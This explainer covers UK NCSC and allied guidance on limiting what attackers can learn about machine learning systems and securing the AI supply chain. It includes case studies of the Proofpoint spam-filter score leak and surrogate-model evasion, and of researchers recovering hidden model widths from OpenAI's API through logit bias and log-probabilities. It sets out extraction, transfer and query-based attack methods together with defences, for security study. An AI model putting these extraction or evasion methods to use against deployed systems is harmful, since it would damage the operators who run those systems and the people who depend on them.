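# Limiting what attackers can learn about AI systems and securing the AI supply chain

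## What the security advice says and the terms it uses

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer finds patterns in data, so programmers don't have to write out the rules. Almost all current artificial intelligence (AI) depends on it, from spam filters to the large language models behind chatbots. These systems have the weaknesses of ordinary software and some of their own. Since 2022, security agencies have published advice for the people who make and run them.

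The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on computer security, gave two closely linked pieces of advice in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). Developers should publish no more about a system than its purpose requires, because attackers use design details, outputs and documents to prepare attacks. Developers should also secure everything that goes into the system or runs it, and keep records of those parts from first design to retirement. NCSC published a revised edition, *Machine learning principles*, in 2024, and other governments and a European standards body have since issued similar texts.

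### How a machine learning system is built and run

A developer starts with data, such as emails, photographs or web pages. For many tasks, someone must also label each example, for instance by marking an email as spam or genuine. The developer then chooses an architecture, which fixes the model's mathematical structure. Training sets the values of the many numbers within that structure, called weights. A program runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The developer saves the weights in one or more files, and anyone who obtains those files and knows the architecture has a copy of the model.

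Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many developers take an existing model, called the parent model, and train it further on a smaller dataset of their own. This is fine-tuning, the usual form of transfer learning. NCSC lists lower costs, shorter training and lower carbon emissions among its benefits.

To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto servers and adds software that prepares the inputs (by resizing a picture, for example), passes them to the model and returns the answers. People reach the model through an app or a web page, and other programs send it queries through an application programming interface (API). Some systems keep training on what users send them, which is called continual learning. Eventually the operator retires the model and either archives or destroys it. An attacker can sometimes work out facts about the training data from the model alone, so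 NCSC advises operators to choose a disposal method that suits the training data.

One organisation rarely supplies all of this. Datasets often come from third parties or straight from the web, and contractors may do the labelling. Parent models come from AI companies and from public hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. Companies and volunteers write the software libraries, and cloud providers rent out the machines. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names the main roles. A developer creates or adapts a model, a system operator deploys it, and a data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps the data intact. A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own records and runs it for its own staff holds all three roles.

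### Attacks, hashes and signatures

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes a working model fail, such as a spam message worded to get past a filter or a photograph with changes too small for people to notice. NCSC also classes prompt injection as evasion. In prompt injection, the attacker writes text that a language model treats as an instruction. In a poisoning attack, the attacker places or alters training data so that the finished model performs badly, or has a backdoor and behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. In an extraction attack, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to estimate its parameters or build a copy. Attackers can use similar methods to recover pieces of the training data or find out whether it included a given person's record.

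An attacker who has copied a model by extraction can use the copy to prepare another attack. The copy serves as a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target on which the attacker can try thousands of inputs with no query limit and nobody reading the logs. Inputs that fool the surrogate may well fool the target too. An attack developed this way is called a transfer attack.

Hashes and signatures protect against tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of a file that contains only the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if a developer publishes the hash of a weights file, anyone who downloads the file can compute its hash and compare the two. If they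 differ, an attacker or a faulty disk changed the file on the way.

An attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. To address this, the developer combines the hash with a secret key to produce a digital signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file, so developers have to guard the key carefully.

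Both tools compare a file with what its source published, so neither detects changes made before publication, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) points out in guidance it revised with seven partner agencies in March 2026. For example, a dataset that someone poisoned before its release still has a valid hash.

### NCSC's principles

NCSC developed its principles by "red teaming" a generic machine learning workflow, which means playing the attacker. It wanted the advice to apply to any kind of data or algorithm. Both editions leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, because developers approach it differently. This omission matters more now than it did in 2022, because reinforcement learning has become a routine part of training large language models.

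Attackers often start with reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. NCSC argues for minimising what they can learn because published details of a model's performance, architecture and training data make the later steps of an attack easier. Its main example is naming the parent of a fine-tuned model. If a company announces that it fine-tuned a certain open-source model, an attacker can download the same parent, make a surrogate from it, and develop a transfer attack on the surrogate. NCSC considers fine-tuned models particularly vulnerable to this because the surrogate and the target share so many properties. Without the announcement, the attacker would have to guess the parent or identify it some other way.

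NCSC describes how much an attacker knows about a model as a scale. It runs from open-box access, where the attacker has complete information about the model's architecture and weights, to closed-box access, where the attacker has no prior knowledge and can only send queries and see the model's decisions. (The 2022 edition uses the terms "transparent box" and "opaque box".) Small leaks move an attacker towards open-box access. NCSC gives the example of a web page that resizes images to the dimensions the model takes, which reveals the shape of the model's input. Detailed outputs, such as a confidence level to several decimal places, also help an attacker. If a company uses one model in many products, or sells it inside a mass-produced device, an attacker who gets into a single copy can prepare an attack that works on all of them.

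NCSC claims only a limited benefit from protecting information about a model. It says this raises the barrier to entry for attackers, but concedes that some techniques still work, with more difficulty, from the model's decisions alone. Neither edition gives figures for how much a given disclosure helps an attacker, so the argument relies on reasoning and a few cases.

NCSC asks organisations to balance openness and security, and does not recommend secrecy for its own sake. Sharing designs and findings benefits everyone who works with machine learning, and openness after an attack helps others defend themselves. Many details are public anyway, because the field grew out of academic research and open publication is still common. Before releasing anything, an organisation should weigh its reasons for sharing (marketing, publication, better security practice) against what an attacker could do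 with the material. It should also consider where the model runs now and where it may end up in future. The review should cover marketing copy, privacy policies and open-source contributions as well as research papers, and people outside the technical team should have a say in it.

In the 2024 edition, NCSC also urges providers to follow the "secure by design" principles that it wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners. One priority of those principles is "radical transparency and accountability". A developer can follow both pieces of advice, for instance by being open about flaws and incidents while keeping the architecture private, but NCSC does not say what to do when the two conflict.

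NCSC refers readers to ATLAS for examples of what attackers do with public information. ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It contains attack techniques, countermeasures, and case studies of real incidents and demonstrations by researchers. NCSC suggests comparing a planned release with the cases in which public information made the attack possible. It names two such cases, one in which attackers evaded an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint and one in which researchers replicated OpenAI's language model GPT-2.

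The first countermeasure in the catalogue is "Limit Public Release of Information". In the November 2024 version, MITRE went further than NCSC by telling organisations to consider withholding their physical locations, researchers' names and department structure as well as technical details, since an attacker may infer from these which techniques, architectures or datasets they use. Any laboratory whose staff publish under their own names would find this advice hard to follow, and withholding such details would probably protect it less than withholding the architecture itself. A separate entry covers the data, algorithms, architectures and saved copies of weights that an organisation uses in production, and anything representative of them.

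NCSC advises securing the supply chain because data determines much of a machine learning model's behaviour, as code does in other software. Whoever collects, cleans or labels the data directly influences what the model will do. This work is expensive, so developers often use other people's datasets and risk some labels being wrong, by accident or on purpose. NCSC's main recommendation is to get data and models from sources that developers have reason to trust. Methods for finding poisoned examples in a dataset exist, but researchers have tested them mostly in academic settings, and NCSC suggests using untrusted data only as a last resort. Staff can be a risk too. An organisation that cannot vet its labellers should split the dataset so that no one person has access to all of it.

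Securing the infrastructure matters most at the training stage, where the data, the parent model, outside software and the new weights all come together. An intruder at this stage can steal these assets or plant something that stays in the system for the rest of its lifetime. Most of the measures are standard computer security: installing updates, restricting access to people who need it, logging each access and change, and requiring two people for sensitive actions. Research machines pose a more specific risk, because a team may begin a project on loosely guarded computers and later decide to turn it into a product. By then any weaknesses may be hard to remove, and an attacker who learned the architecture from the research environment can build a surrogate model and use it to attack the finished system.

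The last of the four themes is tracking assets. Datasets and models change often, so a malicious update is easy to miss among the legitimate ones. NCSC recommends version control, meaning software that records who changed what and when, allows a review before the change takes effect, and can restore an earlier state. Each dataset and model should also have an owner and a machine-readable record of its origin, intended use, hash and date of disposal. One format for this is a bill of materials, which lists a system's components. If a developer discovers poisoned data, they can use the records to find which models used it and which earlier version is safe. Continual learning makes tracking harder because the model keeps changing while in use, and NCSC advises treating every retrained model as a new one.

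Both editions state that the principles "do not provide a checklist". NCSC expects each organisation to judge who might attack it and how much harm a failure would do, and to apply the measures in proportion. This suits a field in which a film recommender and a driverless car face very different risks. It also means that auditors cannot certify a system against the principles and customers cannot demand exact compliance with them.

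### The later guidelines, code and standards

In November 2023 NCSC and CISA published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, written with 21 other agencies and ministries. Agencies from 17 other countries endorsed them. The text, in the edition of the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), follows four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The agencies said that the provider of a component should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because users can seldom see enough of a system to judge its risks. They also made the advice on hashes more definite, asking developers to compute and share hashes or signatures of weights and datasets as soon as training ends.

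The UK code of January 2025 is closer to a rulebook. It has 13 principles with numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Some provisions are specific enough to check. For example, developers shall release hashes for the model components they share with others. Their records of training data from public sources should include at least the source, such as the web page's address, and the date and time of collection. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model shall be able to justify the choice in writing.

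The code has no principle on limiting public information. Its nearest provisions concern the running system. Developers shall apply controls against attacks through an API, such as rate limits, and should test whether a model's outputs let users reverse engineer its non-public aspects. The code turned NCSC's supply chain advice into firm requirements but left out most of its advice on limiting what attackers can learn. A plausible reason is that anyone can check whether a developer published a hash, but deciding whether information is "unnecessarily detailed" takes judgement.

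The UK government planned to submit its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for an international specification, TS 104 223. ETSI (2026) then announced a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. It also has 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to secure end of life.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published the fullest official guidance on the AI supply chain in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The centre's list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), includes new advice to quarantine outside data and test it before use, and to test whether models perform as expected. The agencies distinguish six components of the supply chain but discuss two of them, infrastructure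 and hardware, together.

| Component | What can go wrong | Some recommended measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned, inaccurate or biased data; exposure of sensitive records through the model | Trusted sources, quarantine and testing, records of origin |
| Model | Malicious code in the model file; a backdoor; malware hidden among the weights | File formats that cannot run code, a register of approved versions, performance tests |
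| Software | Flaws in libraries; malicious packages with names close to genuine ones | Malware scans, signatures, a list of software components |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Flaws in the drivers and firmware of AI chips; new protocols that complicate firewalls | Signed drivers and firmware, separate management networks |
| Third-party services | A supplier's weakness that reaches its customers; unclear division of responsibility | Assessment of vendors, security terms and audit rights in contracts |

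The joint guidance covers buyers as well as developers. The agencies tell buyers to look for models with good transparency about training data, safety evaluations and known limitations, but NCSC warns developers against publishing some of this information too freely. A company that sells to known customers can give them the records under contract and withhold them from everyone else. The UK code's approach is roughly similar, asking developers to make documentation available to system operators and data custodians. A developer that releases an open model can't restrict the records this way, because its customers are the public.

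None of these documents binds anyone by itself. NCSC's principles, the 2023 guidelines and the 2026 joint guidance are advice. The UK code is voluntary, so its "shall" provisions are requirements only for organisations that choose to follow it. EN 304 223 has a more formal status, but such a standard gains legal force only when a law or contract refers to it. The Estonian standards catalogue lists this standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as valid from 31 December 2025, with "None" under "Directives or regulations".

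For now, the advice is more likely to become binding through contracts, in which a large customer can require its suppliers to follow it. Under the UK code, a developer or operator that works with an outside provider should make sure that the provider follows the code too. The joint guidance advises buyers to write security requirements into their agreements.

Some legal duties may follow in the UK. In a press release of 12 October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office said the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from AI-related risks. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents, with secondary legislation and consultation to come, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.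 The measures announced that month deal mainly with reporting, understanding and responding to incidents, and do not cover what developers may publish about their systems.

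## An email filter that published its scores: Proofpoint, 2019

Proofpoint's Email Protection product checks a company's incoming mail for spam before passing it to the company's own mail server. In 2019 Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security, a consultancy that tests clients' defences by attacking them, found that the filter wrote its model's scores into email headers, the technical information that travels with a message and that mail programs usually hide. They described how attackers could use machine learning in *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), a talk at the security conference DerbyCon. The code they released with the talk, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), builds a copy of Proofpoint's scoring model from the scores in the headers. In March 2020 the US standards institute NIST published the flaw as CVE-2019-20634, its number in the public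 catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

### From headers to a working copy

A sender can't normally read the headers that a recipient's filter adds to a message. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the scores leaked through bounce messages. Some customers had not set their filter to check whether a recipient existed, so it scored messages to nonexistent addresses and passed them to the mail server, which returned them to the sender with the score headers included. Anyone could therefore send any text to a made-up address at one of these customers and receive a score for it.

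According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers then sent many emails and collected the scores. The headers held several numbers, so they used simple correlation to find the one that best reflected how safe the filter rated a message. They settled on "mlxlogscore", which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages. MLX is the name of Proofpoint's spam engine. A plain rejection would not have revealed the engine's name or the variables it computed.

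The scores helped most in building the dataset. Someone who sees only whether an email arrives can't tell a message that barely passed from one that passed easily. The score distinguishes them, so every email adds information to the dataset, however far it is from the cut-off. A score with 999 possible values can carry almost ten bits of information, while a verdict of "delivered" or "rejected" can carry at most one.

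Pearce and Landers then trained a neural network to predict the score from a message's "bag of words", a record of which words the message contains but not their order. This network was their surrogate model, and they could test wording on it without sending more emails.

Next the researchers searched the surrogate for the words that moved its output most. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" went with good scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" with bad ones. "Unsub" makes sense because bulk mail often has an unsubscribe link. Few spammers would have guessed "tyson", which probably reflects a quirk of Proofpoint's training data. Using what they had learned, the researchers wrote malicious emails that scored better on the real filter and got past it. MITRE's account of the steps doesn't include a success rate.

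Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low". It said that MLX detects only spam, not viruses or other malware, and that mlxlogscore was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block anything. Most customers ran a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint also changed its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy trained on old scores would go out of date.

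These are good reasons to doubt that the attack would have worked for long against a well-configured customer, but they matter less in deciding whether to reveal scores. The researchers only needed a number that rose and fell with the filter's assessment of a message, and an interim score was enough. Proofpoint also acknowledged that the flaw affected every version of Email Protection.

### What a score shows and a verdict hides

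According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter scored each word of an email and labelled the message spam if its overall score was too low. A much simpler filter of the same kind shows why the scores were useful.

Suppose a filter adds up points for the words in an email and delivers any email that scores at least 500. A spammer's message scores 420. The spammer could add any of ten words to the bottom of it. Four would raise the score by 25 points each and six would lower it by 30 each, but the spammer doesn't know which are which.

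If the filter returns scores, the spammer sends the message once unchanged and then once with each of the ten words added separately. The unchanged message scores 420, and the others score either 445 or 390, which shows whether each word raises or lowers the score. A twelfth email, with all four words that raise the score, scores 520 and gets through.

If the filter returns only a verdict, the first 11 emails are all rejected and the spammer doesn't learn which words help. Adding all ten words at once also fails, because the bad ones outweigh the good. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, only the one with every good word and no bad ones reaches a score of 500. A spammer trying combinations at random would need about 500 emails on average.

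A cleverer spammer could pad the message with text from a harmless email until the filter delivers it, then trim the padding until the message only just passes, with a score of 505, say. Adding a bad word would then get the message rejected, so each verdict would again show whether one word is good or bad, as long as the message stays close to the cut-off. Most of the extra work would be in getting the message to that point.

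Attacks on image classifiers work in much the same way. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, set out the usual calculation for a score-based attack, in which the attacker sees the model's confidence scores. Let J be the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The model makes a mistake once J falls below zero. The attacker takes an image x, shifts it by a small amount μ in a random direction u, and computes

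(J(x + μu) − J(x)) / μ × u

This estimates how J changes along u. By repeating the estimate for several directions, the attacker learns roughly how to alter the image so that J falls fastest. In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the model's final answer, and so knows only whether J is above or below zero. If J is above zero both before and after the shift, the attacker hasn't learned which direction lowers it.

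Two years after the Proofpoint talk, Pearce made the same point more briefly in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pearce and Severi, 2021), which ranked model outputs by how useful they are to an attacker. A bare label was "good", a label with one score was "better", and scores for several labels were "best". It still listed Proofpoint's headers as a place to look for such scores.

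### How much hiding the scores helps

The first label-only attack was the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018. Like the cleverer spammer, it starts with an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original image while keeping the answer wrong. Early attacks of this kind often took thousands of queries to alter a single image.

Later label-only methods seemed to close the gap, but under easier conditions. *Back in Black* (2021) collected published results on small pictures of handwritten digits. A label-only method called RayS succeeded every time, with 107 queries on average, and a score-based method succeeded 99.2% of the time with 131. However, RayS could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the limit for the score-based attack. The digit pictures are also an easy case because they are small. Label-only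 methods that work without a surrogate quickly become less efficient as inputs grow, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), and a standard colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers.

For harder images, label-only attacks still need far more queries than score-based attacks. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries per image, while label-only attacks need thousands. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often label-only attacks succeed within a fixed number of queries. The table gives its results for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Any wrong answer counted as a success, and no pixel could change by more than 0.03.

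| Label-only attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (2020) | 10.3% | 12.6% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| Bounce (2024) | 10.1% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% |
| RayS (2020) | 47.9% | 67.6% | 88.4% | 93.4% |
| GuidedRay (2026) | 46.7% | 67.6% | 88.0% | 93.9% |

An attacker who sees only labels can fool this model on more than nine in ten photographs, with 5,000 queries for each. RayS could already do this in 2020, and GuidedRay hardly improves on it here. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, the limit on pixel changes was tighter, and GuidedRay succeeded 28.5% of the time at 1,000 queries and 56.6% at 5,000.

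GuidedRay's main advance is in targeted attacks, where the attacker wants the model to give one particular wrong answer. With one example image of the desired category, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet photographs within 5,000 queries, under a looser pixel limit of 0.2, while RayS never succeeded. With 30 example images, GuidedRay's success rate rose to 77.4%.

Together, these results suggest that an attack on an image classifier takes ten to a hundred times as much effort when scores are hidden. This estimate is rough because the score-based and label-only figures come from different experiments. It may not hold for email, since an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to add or remove whole words.

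The extra queries matter most if somebody is watching for them. An attacker refining one image sends many nearly identical pictures in a row, and *Blacklight* (2020) describes a defence that looks for such runs. It detected Boundary Attacks after fewer than 40 queries on average. A score-based attack that needs only a few dozen queries might finish before the detector reacts, but one that needs thousands has much less chance. Hiding scores therefore works best together with monitoring and limits on how fast a user can send queries.

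Neither measure does much against an attacker who works mainly on a surrogate, because the attacker can train that copy using ordinary, varied queries and without seeing any scores. In another case in MITRE ATLAS, researchers ran a collection of clean and malicious files through Kaspersky's antimalware product, labelled each file with the product's prediction, and trained a copy on those labels. Most of the malware they altered to fool the copy also evaded the product. They had a further advantage because part of Kaspersky's software ran on the user's machine, where they could study which features it extracted from a file.

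The copy doesn't have to be very good. As SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022) explains, attacks on a crude local copy can work against the real model. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a comparison of 59 attacks, note that this can happen even when the two models have very different architectures, provided they do the same task. (Attacks transfer more easily still if both models come from the same parent.)

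Some recent experiments show that an attacker with good surrogates may gain little from scores. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) compares transfer attacks with score-based attacks on eleven image classifiers, using attacks that can alter a picture more freely than a pixel limit allows. The best transfer attack, which sent the target no queries while preparing its images, cut the classifiers' average accuracy to 17.7%. The best score-based attack cut it to 12.1%, using 120 queries at each active step of the attack. With 60 queries per step, it cut accuracy only to 21.3%, a weaker result than the transfer attack's, though its altered pictures looked more natural by a standard measure.

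Attackers can also combine surrogate models with queries to the target. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes a label-only attack that outperformed 13 earlier ones. One version uses surrogates to choose promising directions, then queries the target to check them. Hiding scores doesn't prevent this attack because it needs only the target's labels.

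A developer who has to return scores could falsify them slightly. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the model's raw outputs by a random factor, which changes the confidence figures but not the answer. This improved resistance to one leading score-based attack by up to 80%. They say the method does nothing against label-only attacks. They also broke an earlier defence that distorted scores predictably.

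Changing the model itself probably protects it better. In adversarial training, developers include altered inputs in the training data so that the model learns to handle them. Yuan and colleagues found that this cut GuidedRay's success rate in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 from 81.0% to 5.7% at 5,000 queries. But it also takes more computation and somewhat lowers accuracy on normal inputs. Removing a score from a header has far smaller drawbacks, which is a fair argument for doing it first.

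### Giving each user only the detail they need

NCSC recommends matching the detail of a model's output to the person who receives it. It distinguishes a standard user who sends queries, an engineer who services the system, and an administrator who diagnoses errors. The standard user gets only the answer, while trusted maintainers and developers can see exact values. People who need some insight but aren't fully trusted could get a summary, a graph or less exact numbers, or be allowed fewer queries in a given time. If an operator can choose between settings, the default should be the safe one.

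Less exact scores slow an attack but don't prevent it. If the toy filter rounded its scores to the nearest hundred, the original message would show 400, and so would every version with one added word. But a message with two good words would score 470 and show 500, while any other pair would still show 400. By testing all 45 pairs, the spammer could find the four good words and get through with 57 emails, compared with 12 when the scores were exact. MITRE ATLAS also suggests rounding, along with showing fewer results and using less specific categories. The same concern applies to language models. Their detailed outputs can reveal a model's internal dimensions, and someone can use their ordinary answers to train a rival model.

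Hiding the scores takes away a quick way for users to see that something is wrong, as NCSC acknowledges. Suppose a company's invoices start landing in its customers' spam folders. An administrator who can see the scores can check whether the invoices narrowly missed the cut-off or scored very badly, and whether a change of wording helps. An administrator who sees only the verdict has to experiment, as a spammer would, or ask the supplier. Proofpoint said that removing the score header would not make its filter less effective. But it also said that customers mostly used the header to see scoring results in other services further down the line, and those customers would lose that information.

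Proofpoint's advice largely followed this division. It recommended that customers turn on the check for valid recipients, which stops the bounce messages and leaves the scores available inside the company. Removing the header was optional. This is a sensible compromise for most customers, but it relies on each customer configuring the product correctly, whereas NCSC would prefer a safe default. It also can't keep the scores from an attacker who buys the product or gets into a customer's mailbox.

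Customers also need other information about a filter, and much of it is safer to share. Proofpoint (2026) has since published a model card, a short document describing its detection systems. It lists the kinds of threat the systems look for, their intended customers and the executives who oversee them, none of which an attacker can use to train a surrogate.

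## Token probabilities and the size of a hidden model: OpenAI's API, 2024

A large language model computes a score for every word or word fragment it might write next, often around 100,000 in all. OpenAI's API used to show customers the top few scores. In March 2024, two groups of researchers showed how to use those scores to work out an internal dimension of models whose design OpenAI kept secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the attack on five OpenAI models, carried out with the company's permission. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes the same weakness.

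### How a model's scores reveal its width

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of its layers turn the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The last layer turns h into one score, called a logit, for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. It does this with a matrix W that has v rows and d columns:

z = W h

To get a token's score, the model multiplies each number in that token's row of W by the matching number in h and adds the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

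The vocabulary is much larger than d, the model's width. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192. So the model computes tens of thousands of scores from a few thousand numbers, which limits the combinations of scores it can produce. Every score vector is a sum of the d columns of W, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of h.

Suppose an attacker sends n prompts and places the n score vectors side by side in a matrix Q. If H holds the corresponding hidden vectors, then Q = W H. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a mixture of the others. Every column of Q is a mixture of the d columns of W, so the rank of Q can't exceed d, however many prompts the attacker sends. With at least d sufficiently varied prompts, the rank almost always equals d. The attacker can therefore find d by collecting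 score vectors until new ones stop raising the rank.

Take a tiny model with d = 2 and v = 4.

| Token | Row of W | Score when h = (2, 1) | Score when h = (1, 3) | Score when h = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| sat | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| ran | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The attacker sees only the three columns of scores. The first two are independent, because neither is a multiple of the other. The third is twice the first minus the second (for "cat", 2 × 2 − 1 = 3). Any fourth column would also be a combination of the first two, so the rank stays at 2 and the attacker concludes that d = 2.

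The attacker also has a version of the last layer. The first two columns of scores can stand in for W, since every score vector the model can produce is a mixture of them. But the attacker can't tell what the original W was. If someone doubled every number in W and halved every number in h, the scores would be the same. More generally, for any invertible d by d matrix G,

(W G)(G⁻¹ h) = W h

so the scores fit W G as well as they fit W. This is what researchers mean when they say that the attack recovers the layer "up to" a transformation.

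Computers round numbers, so real score vectors are never exact mixtures of one another. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of Q, which measure how much the data varies in each independent direction. The first d are large and the rest are close to zero. They checked the method on six open models and got the width to within one for five. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of the official 768, and further tests showed that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

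### What the researchers got from OpenAI's models

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for only the five most likely tokens instead of a full vector of scores. A token's log-probability is its score minus a constant shared by all tokens, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores. A setting called logit bias also let customers encourage or forbid certain words by adding or subtracting up to 100 from the scores of chosen tokens.

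Together, the two features exposed every score. The attacker adds 100 to the scores of four tokens, which lifts them into the top five alongside the model's favourite, the token it would otherwise rank first. If the API then reports −1.2 for one of the four and −95 for the favourite, subtracting the added 100 gives −101.2, so that token's true score is 6.2 below the favourite's. Repeating this for a vocabulary of 100,000, four tokens at a time, takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding the width takes far fewer, because it requires the scores of only slightly more than d tokens.

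Carlini and colleagues found the widths of all five models, and OpenAI confirmed that each was exactly right.

| Model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
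| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the last layer of ada and babbage almost perfectly, up to a linear transformation. They did not extract this layer from the other models, in order to protect those models' weights, and they withheld the widths of the two newest models at OpenAI's request.

The rest of each model stayed hidden, including the number of layers and the training data. The attack works because the last step is a plain matrix multiplication. The earlier layers also contain other kinds of steps, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack past even one of these. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 131 million of the roughly 7 billion weights, or 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. The width is probably more useful to a rival, because wider models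 usually have more weights in total and cost more to run.

Finlayson and colleagues had no confirmation from OpenAI, and their estimate is much less certain. They collected nearly 6,000 score vectors from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, and the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still put the width at 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and because corrupted answers would make the width look larger. But about 500 of the answers would have to be corrupted to explain the difference, and babbage-002's width of 1,536 isn't a power of two. Their estimate that the model used around 7 billion weights at a time depends on the width being right.

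Their paper also shows the limits of asking researchers to keep quiet. OpenAI persuaded one team to withhold the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but another team published an estimate the same month.

Finlayson and colleagues argued that the leak was good for customers. The set of score vectors that a model can produce works as a fingerprint, because it changes whenever the weights of the last layer change. If a model's scores change but its fingerprint doesn't, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Customers could check both to detect unannounced updates. The developer of an open model could also use the fingerprint to detect a company selling it under another name in breach of the model's licence, unless the company fine-tunes the model slightly first.

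They concluded that these benefits outweigh the harm to providers. This seems right for the width, since knowing it doesn't let a competitor copy the model. It's less clear for full score vectors, which are also useful for training a copy. They estimated that an attacker who has the fingerprint of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo needs about 800 queries for each further vector, compared with at least 20,000 without it.

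### What providers changed and what outputs still reveal

Carlini's team notified the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, according to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Both companies restricted requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack didn't work on its models.

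OpenAI's customers noticed the change when their code stopped working. Logit bias still influenced which token the model picked, but it no longer changed the log-probabilities that the API returned, as a user explained in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The user had been boosting certain tokens to see the log-probabilities of those tokens alone. A researcher might do the same with the letters A to E to see the probability the model assigns to each answer to a multiple-choice question. After the change, the API no longer returned log-probabilities for letters outside the top few. It did start returning the top 20 log-probabilities, up from five, which reduced the loss, according to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*.

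The attack was still possible after the restriction, but it took more queries. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed equals the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The best version of this method that Carlini and colleagues tested takes 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as the original attack, which got four scores from each query.

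Removing logit bias would have stopped both versions, but customers use it to block unwanted words and to control the format of answers. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would still allow some of these uses. They also showed that a developer can disguise a model's width by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise. This made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 wide.

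OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models, and log-probabilities still reveal small facts about how a model runs. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used the 20 log-probabilities from a single API call to find out which number format a model uses. Each format can represent only certain values, so they searched for a constant that, when added to the log-probabilities, turned all 20 into values the format allows. Limiting the number of queries cannot prevent this attack because it needs only one. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 computed their scores in a 32-bit format and the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in a 16-bit one.

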